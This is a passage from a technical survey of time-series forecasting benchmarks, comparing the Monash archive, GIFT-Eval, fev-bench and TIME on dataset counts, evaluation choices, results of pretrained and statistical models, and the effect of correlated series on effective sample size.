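$$\text{modified sMAPE}=\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}\frac{200\,|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\max\bigl(|y_t|+|\hat y_t|+0.1,\;0.6\bigr)}$$

If the actual value is zero, a forecast of 0.1 now scores 33% and a forecast of 50 scores almost 200%, whereas ordinary sMAPE gives both 200%. But the limit is fixed at 0.6, so its effect depends on the unit of the data. The traffic data record the share of time that vehicles occupy a stretch of road, and most of the values are far below 0.6. On these data, the modified measure lowers Theta's score from 82.4% to 8.7% and TBATS's from 70.6% to 12.6%, so Theta appears more accurate than TBATS instead of less.

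The baselines help in checking a new method, but some were easy to beat. The seasonal ARIMA variant used only one wave for each cycle, and the Monash team notes that tuning this setting might have improved the results. The seven methods did not include the seasonal naive forecast, a natural minimum standard for hourly data. Because of the computation required, the team did not run any of the seven on the London smart meters, the wind farms or the two longest single series, so the archive's largest energy datasets had no reference scores at first. By 2022, according to Hyndman, the archive offered results for 13 methods.

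### What users still had to decide

Godahewa and colleagues published their forecasts and the code for loading the data and scoring the baselines, but they did not provide a common testing program that every new method had to use. Shchur and colleagues therefore class the archive as a set of standalone datasets, whose users may choose different horizons, forecast origins, error measures and ways of averaging.

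For the San Francisco traffic data, the first version of the archive's paper used a forecast horizon of 168 hours, while Hugging Face lists 48. A method tested on the shorter horizon could appear to beat the published baselines without being any better.

The archive's tests also leave out covariates. For example, electricity demand in Australia depends heavily on the weather, and the original source of the Victorian electricity series gave the temperature for every half-hour, but the archive describes only a single series of demand. The tests don't cover joint forecasting of several variables either, although the published paper mentions multivariate models as a target. Kim and colleagues mark 11 of the 30 datasets as multivariate, and in each of these all series have the same length, so researchers could set up such tests themselves.

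The archive's error measures all apply to point forecasts, so they don't assess how well a method estimates uncertainty.

### How later collections reused the data

Developers of pretrained models need large amounts of varied data, and the Monash archive was an obvious place to find it. *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models* (2024) calls the archive the academic community's default source of open time series and uses it for training. The researchers left out very noisy datasets because this made training more stable. That is reasonable for training, but a test on the remaining data would be easier than one on the full archive.

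The data collection for Chronos, Amazon's family of pretrained models, has 26 folders whose names begin with "monash", according to Hugging Face. Shchur and colleagues also took some of fev-bench's datasets from the Monash archive and added data from other sources to get tasks with covariates.

*Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024), the paper on another pretrained model, Moirai, describes LOTSA, a training collection of about 231 billion observations that includes most of the Monash archive. For many of the datasets, the researchers held out the last forecast horizon for testing. The model had therefore been trained on the earlier part of each series it was tested on, which they call in-distribution evaluation, as opposed to zero-shot. The researchers trained on the full series of seven yearly and quarterly datasets, because some of these series would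 have been too short for the model after a split.

Datasets can also change when researchers copy them. LOTSA's version of M1 Yearly has 106 series, while the archive's has 181. Its version of Tourism Yearly has 419, while the archive's has 518. Two papers that report results on "M1 Yearly" may therefore have used quite different samples.

*Moirai-MoE* (2024), which introduces a later version of the model, follows the same approach and tests it on 29 Monash datasets. The test excludes the seven datasets that Moirai's researchers had used in full for training. Theta had the lowest mean MASE on four of the excluded datasets (M3 Yearly, M3 Quarterly, M4 Yearly and Tourism Yearly). The researchers had a technical reason to leave them out, but doing so removed most of the datasets on which a simple local method had done best.

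## Three archives for pretrained models

A researcher who tests an ordinary neural network on the Monash archive trains it on the early part of each dataset and forecasts the rest. The result shows how well the network learns from that dataset. The developer of a pretrained model instead claims that it can forecast datasets it was never trained on. Testing this claim requires an archive with many tasks from different fields, and data that the developer has not used for training.

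Running a model on many tasks has become fast. On fev-bench, one of the archives described here, the pretrained model Chronos-2 typically takes 0.8 seconds per 100 series. TFT, a neural network that users have to train on each dataset, takes almost 14 minutes.

| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2024 | 2025, revised 2026 | 2026 |
| Datasets, by its own count | 23 | 96 | 50 |
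| Tasks | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Tasks with covariates | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Horizons per dataset | One or three | One | One or three |
| Separate training corpus | Yes | No | No |
| Methods tested that are not pretrained | 13 | 12 | 1 |

### GIFT-Eval

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, complained that developers of pretrained models each used different training and test data, so nobody could compare their results fairly. Most of the team worked at Salesforce, which also develops Moirai. They built their archive in four steps:

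1. They collected 15 univariate and eight multivariate datasets from seven fields, with about 144,000 series at ten frequencies, from every ten seconds to yearly.
2. They gave each dataset a short horizon at each of its frequencies, which makes 55 tasks. Well-known datasets such as M4 kept their established horizons.
3. For 21 of these 55 combinations, they added a medium horizon ten times as long and a long one 15 times as long. This brings the total to 97 tasks, which they call configurations.
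4. They set aside the last 10% of each dataset for rolling-origin evaluation, with test windows one horizon long.

Multiplying the short horizon is simple but, like the Informer test, does not account for what users need. For example, hourly and five-minute data both have horizons of 48, 480 and 720 steps.

GIFT-Eval also comes with a training corpus of 88 other datasets, with 4.5 million series and about 230 billion observations. A developer who trains only on this corpus can report a zero-shot result without worrying about overlap with the test data. Aksu and colleagues trained versions of Moirai on it to show that this works. But developers can also train on other data, and the original training data of Moirai, Chronos and Google's TimesFM partly overlapped with GIFT-Eval.

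The 2024 results below give each method's CRPS as a fraction of the seasonal naive forecast's, so lower is better.

| Method | Type | All tasks | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | Neural network trained on each dataset | **0.563** | 0.628 | **0.519** | **0.437** |
| Moirai (large) | Pretrained | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.625 | 0.539 |
| TFT | Neural network trained on each dataset | 0.596 | 0.676 | 0.529 | 0.453 |
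| Chronos (large) | Pretrained | 0.629 | **0.586** | 0.751 | 0.621 |
| ARIMA | Statistical | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.863 | 0.843 |
| Theta | Statistical | 1.41 | 0.956 | 1.96 | 2.06 |

In 2024, the best method was still a network trained separately on each dataset, but Moirai's error was only 5% higher than PatchTST's, and pretrained models led on short horizons. Aksu and colleagues attribute the weaker long-range results of Chronos and TimesFM to the models' reuse of their own forecasts as inputs, which lets errors build up.

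Pretrained models also did worse than trained networks on data from transport, websites and cloud computing. Aksu and colleagues suspect that the models' training data covered these fields poorly. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* similarly argues that a model's zero-shot accuracy depends heavily on the fields it was trained on. If so, a model's average accuracy over many fields partly measures how well its training data match the archive.

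### fev-bench

Shchur and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, built fev-bench from existing public data, but 40 of its 96 datasets had rarely or never served to test pretrained models. They grouped the 100 tasks by source:

| Source | Tasks |
|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval's collection | 21 |
| Forecasting competitions, including M5 | 20 |
| Energy data, such as electricity prices in five markets | 17 |
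| Measurements from monitored computer systems | 15 |
| Economic statistics | 12 |
| Other, such as COVID-19 cases and air quality | 15 |

fev-bench also restores covariates that other archives had removed, such as the prices and promotions in M5.

Shchur and colleagues use only one horizon per dataset, because several horizons on the same data produce related tasks that add little information. They describe the horizons as realistic, but only the competition datasets come with their own. For the rest, the horizon depends mostly on the frequency of the data. Daily hospital admissions in Riyadh and daily electricity data from Texas both get a 28-day horizon, although a hospital and a power company may need to plan over different periods.

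The number of forecast origins depends on how many series a dataset has. A dataset with fewer than ten series gets up to 20 origins, one with 10 to 2,000 series gets up to ten, and a larger one gets a single origin. The French electricity price task, for example, has a single series and 20 origins, while each M5 task has one origin, as in the original competition.

### TIME

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) saw progress on GIFT-Eval slowing and worried that model developers had already trained on many of the older public datasets. They therefore collected 50 datasets from government websites, research and industry partners, open repositories and competitions that other archives had rarely or never used. Examples include free spaces in Singapore's car parks, influenza cases in 15 countries and regions, and ocean currents off Australia.

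The team first checked each dataset by hand for regular timestamps, sufficient length and visible patterns. A program then screened every variate:

- It filled in missing timestamps and flagged variates that were too short or had too many missing values.
- It flagged nearly constant variates, for example those in which the five most common values made up at least half of all observations.
- It flagged variates that a statistical test could not distinguish from pure noise.
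- It replaced extreme outliers with the previous valid value. An outlier had to lie at least nine interquartile ranges from the local median, so that genuine spikes would survive.
- It flagged pairs of variates that were so highly correlated that one might be redundant.

People made the final decision on the flagged variates, with advice from the language model Gemini 3 Pro. Strong correlation between two car parks was a reason to remove one, but the team kept strongly correlated economic indicators because such links are normal in an economy. The screening makes the data cleaner than what many forecasters work with, since a shop, for example, still has to forecast sales of a product when they look like noise.

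The team also used the language model to help choose horizons that suit each application. The car park horizons are four hours, one day and one week, because parking follows a weekly routine. The horizons for hourly wind data are one day, three days and one week, because wind is too chaotic to forecast hour by hour much further ahead. In all, 24 datasets have three horizons and 26 have one, which makes 98 tasks. These choices are more sensible than a fixed multiple, but a survey of people who use such forecasts would be better evidence of what they need.

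The datasets are new to benchmarks, but much of the data is not recent. One dataset covers sales from 2009 to 2011, and others cover American commodity production and imports, mostly from the early to mid-20th century. The electricity prices come from a 2021 collection that fev-bench also uses. Two sources, one on deliveries and one on factory machines, are simulated.

### Why the dataset counts disagree

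Aksu and colleagues count 23 datasets in GIFT-Eval. Shchur and colleagues count 55 because they treat each frequency as a separate dataset, so hourly and daily versions of the same traffic data count as two. They count their own archive, fev-bench, the same way, and M5 appears in it as three datasets (daily, weekly and monthly). By GIFT-Eval's method, fev-bench would have roughly 40 to 60 datasets instead of 96, depending on whether the 15 sets of computer measurements count separately.

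Qiao and colleagues also count each frequency separately. The Australian ocean currents make up five of TIME's 50 datasets, which come from only about 36 distinct sources.

Task counts can differ too. Shchur and colleagues list 50 tasks for TIME, apparently because they count each dataset once, although they count GIFT-Eval's horizons separately. They also list 42 datasets for the Monash archive, while Hugging Face lists 30. A claim that one archive is larger than another therefore means little unless the same person counted both.

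### Results on fev-bench

The scores below come from the 2026 revision of the fev-bench paper. The skill score is the average percentage by which a method reduces the error of the seasonal naive forecast. The runtime is the median time per 100 series, including any training on the dataset.

| Method | Type | Skill score, quantile loss | Skill score, MASE | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
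| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 47.3% | 35.5% | 0.8 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 42.6% | 30.0% | 0.2 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Pretrained | 42.2% | 30.2% | 1.9 |
| TabPFN-TS | Pretrained | 41.5% | 29.8% | 109.4 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Pretrained | 38.9% | 26.5% | 0.3 |
| TFT | Neural network trained on each dataset | 32.2% | 20.5% | 828.8 |
| PatchTST | Neural network trained on each dataset | 30.1% | 18.4% | 663.6 |
| CatBoost | Gradient-boosted trees | 23.0% | 23.7% | 29.5 |
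| ARIMA | Statistical | 21.3% | 11.6% | 20.1 |
| Statistical ensemble | Statistical | 20.7% | 16.4% | 146.9 |
| Theta | Statistical | 5.5% | 11.0% | 3.3 |
| Exponential smoothing | Statistical | −26.8% | 2.3% | 3.5 |

PatchTST led GIFT-Eval in 2024, but all nine pretrained models scored higher than it on fev-bench. Better pretrained models probably explain much of the change, since Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 date from late 2025. The test was also different, because Aksu and colleagues searched extensively for good settings for each neural network, while Shchur and colleagues describe such a search only for the gradient-boosted trees.

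The ranking of models also depends on whether they are scored on point forecasts (MASE) or probabilistic forecasts (quantile loss). Exponential smoothing was slightly better than the seasonal naive forecast on MASE but much worse on quantile loss, so the ranges around its central forecasts must have been poor on some tasks. CatBoost beat all the trained neural networks on MASE but none of them on quantile loss.

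### Results on TIME

Qiao and colleagues tested 12 pretrained models. The table gives each model's average error as a fraction of the seasonal naive forecast's. The last column gives the equivalent figure from fev-bench, where available.

| Model | Released | TIME, MASE | TIME, CRPS | fev-bench, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | October 2025 | 0.662 | 0.556 | 0.645 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | October 2025 | 0.669 | 0.567 | 0.698 |
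| TiRex | May 2025 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.700 |
| Toto | May 2025 | 0.698 | 0.584 | 0.718 |
| Moirai 2.0 | August 2025 | 0.703 | 0.588 | 0.728 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | December 2024 | 0.718 | 0.620 | – |
| Chronos-Bolt | November 2024 | 0.733 | 0.620 | 0.735 |
| Kairos | September 2025 | 0.739 | 0.644 | – |
| Sundial | May 2025 | 0.758 | 0.663 | 0.753 |
| TimesFM 1.0 | May 2024 | 0.788 | 0.689 | – |
| VisionTS++ | August 2025 | 0.805 | 0.671 | – |
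| Moirai | June 2024 | 0.826 | 0.666 | – |

The seven models that appear in both columns have the same order on MASE, although the two archives share little data. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one archive's choice of datasets. It also helps with a conflict of interest. Amazon develops both fev-bench and Chronos-2, so the model's first place there would be less convincing without the result from TIME. (Two of TIME's authors work at Datadog, which makes Toto.)

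Chronos-2 leads TimesFM 2.5 by only 0.007 on TIME, compared with 0.053 on fev-bench. One likely reason is that fev-bench includes covariates, which Chronos-2 can use but TimesFM 2.5 ignores, while TIME has none.

Newer versions of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai all did better on TIME than older versions. Qiao and colleagues take this as a sign of real progress rather than closer fitting to old benchmarks. However, Kairos and VisionTS++, which came out in the second half of 2025, did worse than Chronos-Bolt from 2024.

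The overall average also gives some sources a lot of weight. Measurements from Australian coastal waters are used in 39 of the 98 tasks, because each of the 13 datasets from there has three horizons.

Almost all of these results are for models released by late 2025, so they do not show which model is best in December 2026. Neither paper tests newer models such as TimesFM-3, t0-beta and Timestral. All three archives have public leaderboards, which can change after a paper appears.

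### TIME's analysis by pattern

Most archives break down results by field or frequency. Qiao and colleagues group the variates by their patterns instead, because an electricity series may resemble a traffic series more than another electricity series. They split each variate into a trend $T$, a seasonal part $S$ and a remainder $R$, and calculate the strength of the trend as

$$\text{trend strength}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(T+R)}\right)$$

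If the remainder has a variance of 1 and the trend and remainder together have a variance of 4, the trend strength is 0.75. Seasonal strength uses the same formula with $S$ in place of $T$. A variate counts as having a strong trend or strong seasonality if that strength is above the archive's median. A further test separates *stationary* variates, whose average level and variability stay roughly the same over time, from the other 17%.

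The table gives the MASE of four models as a fraction of the seasonal naive forecast's.

| Variates | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 | Toto | Moirai (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong trend | **0.590** | 0.603 | 0.654 | 0.791 |
| Weak trend | **0.630** | 0.651 | 0.669 | 0.769 |
| Strong seasonality | **0.565** | 0.588 | 0.650 | 0.846 |
| Weak seasonality | **0.654** | 0.664 | 0.671 | 0.718 |
| Stationary | **0.605** | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.790 |
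| Not stationary | 0.615 | **0.612** | 0.624 | 0.739 |

The 12 models differ most on strongly seasonal series, where their scores range from 0.565 to 0.846. On weakly seasonal series, the scores range only from 0.654 to 0.732. Much of the best models' lead seems to come from predicting regular cycles more accurately. Most models also beat the seasonal naive forecast by more when the trend is strong, partly because that forecast ignores trends.

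Stationarity changes some of the rankings. Toto comes third on non-stationary variates but sixth on stationary ones. Only six of the 12 models on MASE and three on CRPS gain more over the seasonal naive forecast on non-stationary variates, in several cases by a tiny margin. These scores do not support Qiao and colleagues' claim that most models do.

A larger problem is that this analysis weights every variate equally. Of the 6,625 variates, 4,677 (71%) record processor use on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which accounts for only three of the 98 tasks in the overall ranking. The pattern scores therefore mostly describe cloud computing. This may help explain why they differ from the overall ranking. Qiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the level at which they average the results.

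### The dispute over weak baselines

Some forecasting researchers doubt that such results show an advantage over older methods. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, accepts that pretrained models have changed how people produce forecasts, because one model can replace many that each have to be fitted. But he does not think anyone has shown a general improvement in accuracy.

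Hyndman relies partly on Bergmeir's *LLMs and Foundational Models* (2024). According to Hyndman, Bergmeir found that the statistical methods in such comparisons were often badly implemented, selectively chosen or missing. Some papers tested individual methods, although the evidence for statistical forecasting favored combinations. In a 2024 talk, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, Bergmeir also argued that common but inadequate tests can hide the weaknesses of pretrained models.

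The objection clearly applies to TIME, which compares pretrained models only with the seasonal naive forecast, a method that is easy to beat on noisy data. If a series is normally distributed noise around a fixed level, the seasonal naive forecast copies old noise into the future. Forecasting the fixed level every time gives an average error 29% lower, or a score of 0.71 in the tables above. Most of the 12 models scored close to 0.7 on variates with weak seasonality, so a simple average of past values might have done nearly as well on some of those variates. TIME can show which pretrained model is better, but it doesn't test whether any of them beats a good statistical method.

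GIFT-Eval includes ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta, but no combination of them. Its Theta forecasts had a CRPS 41% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's, which is surprising because Theta won M3. Theta's large errors at medium and long horizons suggest that this version was unsuitable for many of the tasks.

fev-bench provides a better test because its statistical ensemble is the median of four models that did well in M4. The skill scores imply that Chronos-2's error is 34% lower than the ensemble's on quantile loss and 23% lower on MASE. Covariates cannot explain the whole gap. TiRex ignores them, as the ensemble does, and its MASE is still 16% lower. For comparison, the winner of M4 beat that competition's benchmark by almost 10%.

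The ensemble did have some handicaps, which Shchur and colleagues imposed to limit its running time:

- It exceeded the limit of six hours on four tasks, where it received the seasonal naive forecast's score.
- It could not model cycles longer than 200 steps. One day has 288 five-minute steps, so the ensemble could not capture the daily cycle on the 13 tasks with data recorded every minute or every five minutes.
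- It could use only the last 1,000 values of each series, while Chronos-2 could use 8,192.

The failures and the limit on cycles affected at most 17 tasks. Even if removing both halved the ensemble's error on all 17, its skill score on quantile loss would rise only from 20.7% to about 30%. Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model that also ignores covariates, scores 38.9%. The shorter history may have raised the ensemble's error on other tasks, but probably not enough to explain the remaining difference.

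The choice of tasks affects the results somewhat. Giving each group of frequencies the same weight, which makes monthly, quarterly and yearly data count for more, raises the ensemble to 23.2% and lowers Chronos-2 to 44.1%.

fev-bench therefore answers much of the objection about statistical methods, at least for an automatic ensemble. It is a less demanding test against experts. Its gradient-boosted trees use a standard procedure on every dataset, whereas the leading M5 teams tailored theirs to one retailer. A team that worked for weeks on one task might beat Chronos-2 there. The comparison also assumes that developers have correctly reported any overlap between their training data and the test data.

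### Speed and cost

Hyndman also objects that benchmarks rarely report how quickly a model responds at the volume a business needs, or what it costs to run. He argues that a model with a slightly better score may be the wrong choice if it takes ten times as long. He considers statistical methods cheap, fast and easy to explain.

The runtimes from fev-bench only partly support this view. At the median speeds, forecasting 30,490 series, the number at M5's lowest level, would take Chronos-2 about four minutes, Theta 17 minutes and the statistical ensemble more than 12 hours. But the pretrained models ran on a graphics processor and the statistical methods on an ordinary server with 16 processor cores, so the times do not translate directly into costs. The times also exclude the pretrained models' original training, which the developer pays for.

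Speed also varies greatly among the pretrained models. TabPFN-TS takes about 500 times as long as TiRex and has a slightly lower skill score. The two would look almost interchangeable on accuracy alone. fev-bench's runtimes show the difference, but they do not cover other things on Hyndman's list, such as hosting costs, sudden changes in a series, or how a company would detect and explain a bad forecast.

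## Number and length of series

A forecasting collection can be large because it has many series or because its series are long. M4 has 100,000 series with about 25 million values in total, or roughly 250 each. The longest series that Godahewa and colleagues put into the Monash archive has 7,397,222 values, which record the solar power output of one Australian site every four seconds, starting in August 2019. It covers only about 342 days but has almost 30% as many values as all of M4.

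### What many series and long series offer

Averaging over more series gives a more precise result. Suppose method A's MASE is 0.02 lower than method B's on average, but the gap varies between series with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the series are independent, the standard error of the average gap is 0.3 divided by the square root of their number. With 100 series it is 0.03, so A's lead could easily be luck. With 10,000 series it is 0.003, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck. More series can also cover more kinds of pattern, and they give global models more training examples.

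*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) tests this on real scores. The researchers took a benchmark with 190 variables, drew random subsets of 10 to 190 variables, 20 of each size, and compared the same models on each subset. With 10 to 40 variables, the models' scores overlapped widely and their order could change from one subset to the next. The order became steadier as the subsets grew, though part of this was inevitable, since any two subsets of 180 variables share at least 170.

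Long series provide repeated cycles, more test periods and enough data to fit a flexible model. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, give the example of a linear model that predicts from the last 40 values. Fitting it to one series takes at least 80 observations, and realistically 400 to 4,000 (10 to 100 per coefficient), while the median yearly series in M4 has 29.

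The number of seasonal cycles in a series depends on its frequency as well as its number of values. The solar series contains about 342 daily cycles but covers less than a year, so a method cannot learn the yearly cycle from it. A monthly series with 120 values covers ten yearly cycles.

Neighbouring values in a long series also tend to be similar, so each new one adds less information than an independent observation would. If each value depends on the previous one with correlation $\rho$, a standard approximation for the effective number of observations is

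$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses this formula to make comparisons fair. A series of 18,000 values with a correlation of 0.8 and one of 3,000 values with a correlation of 0.2 both count as 2,000 independent observations. If the correlation between neighbouring solar readings were 0.999, the 7.4 million values would count as about 3,700. That figure is only a rough illustration because the formula ignores the daily cycle.

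### Why correlated series add little

Series in an archive can provide overlapping evidence about a forecasting method. If a heatwave raises electricity demand across a region, a method that handles heat badly will forecast all the region's series poorly. A thousand such series provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated ones.

Suppose a researcher averages the results of $n$ series, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two results is $r$. The variance of the average is then

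$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

Independent results would give $\sigma^2$ divided by their number, so the correlated series are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. As $n$ grows, this approaches a ceiling of $1/r$. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the same formula and ceiling for a different problem, repeated attempts by an AI model at the same question.

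| Number of series | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 5.0 |

Even with a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 series are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and adding 99,000 more barely changes that number. In the example of methods A and B, the standard error with 1,000 series would be 0.07 instead of 0.009, far too large to confirm a lead of 0.02.

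The formula assumes that every series has the same weight and that the results vary by about the same amount. The correlation $r$ is between the results, here the gaps between two methods' errors, not the series themselves. Sales of two products may rise and fall together while the gaps between the methods' errors are unrelated. The formula describes how well an average would carry over to other series and periods. Comparing the averages is enough to find out which method did better on these 1,000 series last month.

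In practice, nobody knows $r$ exactly. Estimating it takes several forecast origins, because one unusual month could favour the same method on every series.

Series are often correlated in groups. For example, 1,000 series from 20 companies, 50 from each, count as about 25 independent series if the correlation is 0.8 within a company and zero between companies. Doubling the number of series from each company leaves the count at about 25, while adding 20 more companies raises it to about 50.

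*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice on industrial maintenance, has a similar structure. Its questions come in groups of about 45, with each group generated from one rule, and the correlation within a group is about 0.9. The effective number of questions is therefore only 127 to 133, too few to separate the leading models statistically.

*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) applies this concern to pretrained forecasting models. It concludes that leaderboards rank models more finely than a few dozen datasets can justify, and that more independent data would help more than further submissions. The exception is BOOM, a benchmark of measurements from monitored computer systems, whose 2,554 series are enough to separate its top ten models if each counts as an independent source. But if the average correlation between their results were just 0.01, the 2,554 series would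 count as only 96 independent sources.

### How composition sets the weights

The mix of series determines what an average measures. The table shows the composition of GIFT-Eval's test data, calculated from the counts published by Aksu and colleagues. The task counts are derived from the average ranks they report for each field.

| Field | Share of series | Share of observations | Tasks (of 97) |
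|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | 69% | 16% | 6 |
| Nature | 23% | 2.0% | 15 |
| Sales | 2.6% | 0.4% | 4 |
| Web and cloud computing | 2.4% | 11% | 20 |
| Energy | 1.4% | 47% | 32 |
| Transport | 0.9% | 24% | 15 |
| Healthcare | 0.7% | 0.08% | 5 |

Suppose method B has the same average scaled error in every field, and method A's errors are 10% lower than B's in economics and finance, 10% higher in energy and the same elsewhere. A's average error is then 6.8% lower than B's if every series has the same weight, but 3.1% higher if every observation does. Healthcare has little effect in either case, since halving its errors would lower the average over observations by only 0.04%. GIFT-Eval's overall score instead gives each task the same weight, so energy gets a third of the total.

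The paper's abstract gives the test data as 177 million data points, but its tables add up to 158 million. The difference seems to come from multivariate series. The tables count each time step once, even if it contains several variates. Counting each variate separately gives 177.1 million and would also raise the share of web and cloud data from 11% to 19%, because most of those series have two variates.

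The economics and finance group is M4 without 26 of its yearly series, so the same tables show how M4's data divide by frequency. Yearly, quarterly and monthly data make up 95% of the series but only 57% of the observations, while daily data make up 4% of the series and 40% of the observations.

### Why more series favour global models

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a global model's single function need not be more restrictive than a set of local ones. For any set of local forecasts, some single function reproduces them all, however different the series are. The function receives each series' whole history, so it can give different forecasts for different histories. If two histories are identical, a local method also makes the same forecast for both, because it has the same data.

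The proof does not show that a training procedure would find this function. It also requires the function to take the entire history as input. A global model that uses only the last 12 values cannot distinguish two series that differ only in earlier values, while a local method can fit a different formula to each. Global models may therefore need to use values from further back.

The second part of the argument concerns overfitting. Let $K$ be the number of series and $N$ the effective number of observations in each, and scale the errors to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error on new data satisfies

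$$E_{\text{new}}<E_{\text{training}}+\sqrt{\frac{C+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

Here $C$ measures a method's complexity as the logarithm of the number of functions available to it. A local method that uses one of three functions for each of $K$ series has $3^K$ possible combinations, so its $C$ is $K\log 3$ and grows with every series added. A global model uses one function for all series, so its $C$ stays the same. Adding series therefore shrinks the possible gap between training error and error on new data for a global model, but hardly changes it for a local method.

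For example, suppose each series has 50 effective observations, a local method estimates one coefficient per series, and a global model estimates 25 coefficients in all. A computer typically stores a coefficient in 64 bits, which allows $2^{64}$ values and adds about 44 to $C$. With $\delta=0.05$, the square root comes to:

| Number of series | Local, one coefficient each | Global, 25 coefficients |
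|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 617 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The local method has the better guarantee with ten series, but the global model has a much better one with 617, even though it is far more complex than the model the local method fits to each series.

These are worst-case limits, and a method with a better limit can still forecast worse. A gap of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 is nearly useless as a guarantee, so the formula is mainly useful for comparing the two approaches as a collection grows. It also assumes that the series are independent, though not that they are similar. If they are correlated, as sales in one shop usually are, a thousand series protect less against overfitting than the formula suggests.

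### Tests of the theory

Montero-Manso and Hyndman used least squares to fit one linear formula to all 617 monthly series from the first M-competition, varying the number of past values it used. With about 25 past values, the formula was more accurate than exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta fitted to each series separately. It had 25 coefficients, compared with about 1,600 for the ARIMA models across the whole set. Least squares is much older than the M-competition, so a participant in 1982 could in principle have done the same.

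The global formula also won on most of their other datasets, including cash withdrawals, hospital counts and road traffic. On the CIF 2016 and FRED-MD data, it beat only two of the three main local methods. The number of series cannot fully explain this difference, because those datasets have 72 and 107 series, and the global formula won on a dataset of COVID-19 deaths with only 56. The comparisons involve some hindsight, because the researchers tried every possible number of past values and judged the results on the test data.

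Two further experiments help to explain the success of global models. Local methods usually fitted the training data more closely than global ones but lost more accuracy on new data, as one would expect if they were overfitting. The researchers also divided M4's 48,000 monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted a separate linear formula to each group. This was more accurate than either the local methods or a single formula for all the series. Since the groups were random, their series were no more alike than those in the full set, so the gain must have come from the extra flexibility of using ten formulas.

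The length of the series limits how many past values a global model can use. A linear formula that uses 60 past values cannot forecast a series with only 50. On all 1,428 monthly series of M3, where the shortest series set this limit, the linear formula was much less accurate than the local methods, though a neural network nearly matched them. On only the series long enough for the formula to use more past values, the linear formula was the most accurate.

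Pooled regression, the only global baseline in the Monash archive, normally used 15 past values on monthly data and was less accurate than exponential smoothing and Theta on M3 and M4. Fifteen may have been too few, because on the M1 data the global formula's error fell by almost 30% when the number of past values rose from 12 to 13, and fell again after 24.

Global models have an advantage when a collection contains many series, provided each series is long enough to supply the past values the models need. Local methods have a better chance when there are few series, and simple ones are preferable if those series are also short. Very few entrants in the early M-competitions made use of the number of series, because most forecast each series separately.

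Pretrained models have already learned from other series, so they do not depend on the test collection in this way and should be most useful where a dataset is too small to train a network. The 2024 GIFT-Eval results fit this. Pretrained models did best on most daily to yearly data, while networks trained on each dataset tended to lead on hourly data and on data recorded every few minutes. But the long horizons in GIFT-Eval occur mainly at high frequencies, and some pretrained models were weak at long horizons, so the length of the training data may not be the main cause of this pattern.

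### Test windows and computing limits

A long series can supply many test windows, one for each forecast origin. In fev-bench, datasets with fewer series get more windows, a rule Shchur and colleagues chose to balance reliability against the amount of computation. They also require at least $2h+1$ observations before the first window, where $h$ is the horizon. The hospital data, with 767 series, could have up to ten windows under the general rule, but each series has only 84 months and the horizon is 12 months. Five windows would leave 24 months of history, one too few, so the task has four.

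| fev-bench task | Series | Windows | Forecasts | Period covered by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European electricity load, every 15 minutes | 6 | 20 | 120 | 20 days |
| Hospital, monthly | 767 | 4 | 3,068 | 4 years |
| M5, daily | 30,490 | 1 | 30,490 | 4 weeks |

M5 has by far the most forecasts, but they all cover the same four weeks, so one unusual event could affect thousands of them. The electricity task has more windows but tests only 20 of the roughly 1,826 days in each series. More windows would make both tests more reliable but would take longer to run. At its median speed, the statistical ensemble would need about five days for ten M5 windows.

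GIFT-Eval's rule of testing on the last 10% of each dataset also gives long series room for more test windows. The rule cannot apply literally to the shortest series, because a tenth of a 60-month series is only six months, while the forecast horizon for M4's monthly data is 18 months.

Computing limits also affect which methods appear in the results. Godahewa and colleagues had to leave the Monash archive's largest energy datasets without baselines and omit pooled regression from the daily Web Traffic results. On solar data recorded every ten minutes, they limited pooled regression to the last 50 values, about eight hours, so its forecasts could not use the value from the same time the previous day.

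Aksu and colleagues gave each statistical method one day per dataset on a server with 96 processor cores, and substituted the seasonal naive forecast if the method ran out of time. They also limited these methods to 1,000 values of history, which is three and a half days of five-minute data and too short to learn a weekly cycle. Moirai could use up to 8,000 values, or almost 28 days, although TimesFM used only 512. GIFT-Eval results on the longest series therefore partly reflect how much history each method could use.

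## Univariate series, multivariate series and covariates

A grocer wants to forecast next week's daily ice cream sales at two shops, one in a railway station and one by a beach. An archive can store the grocer's data in three forms.

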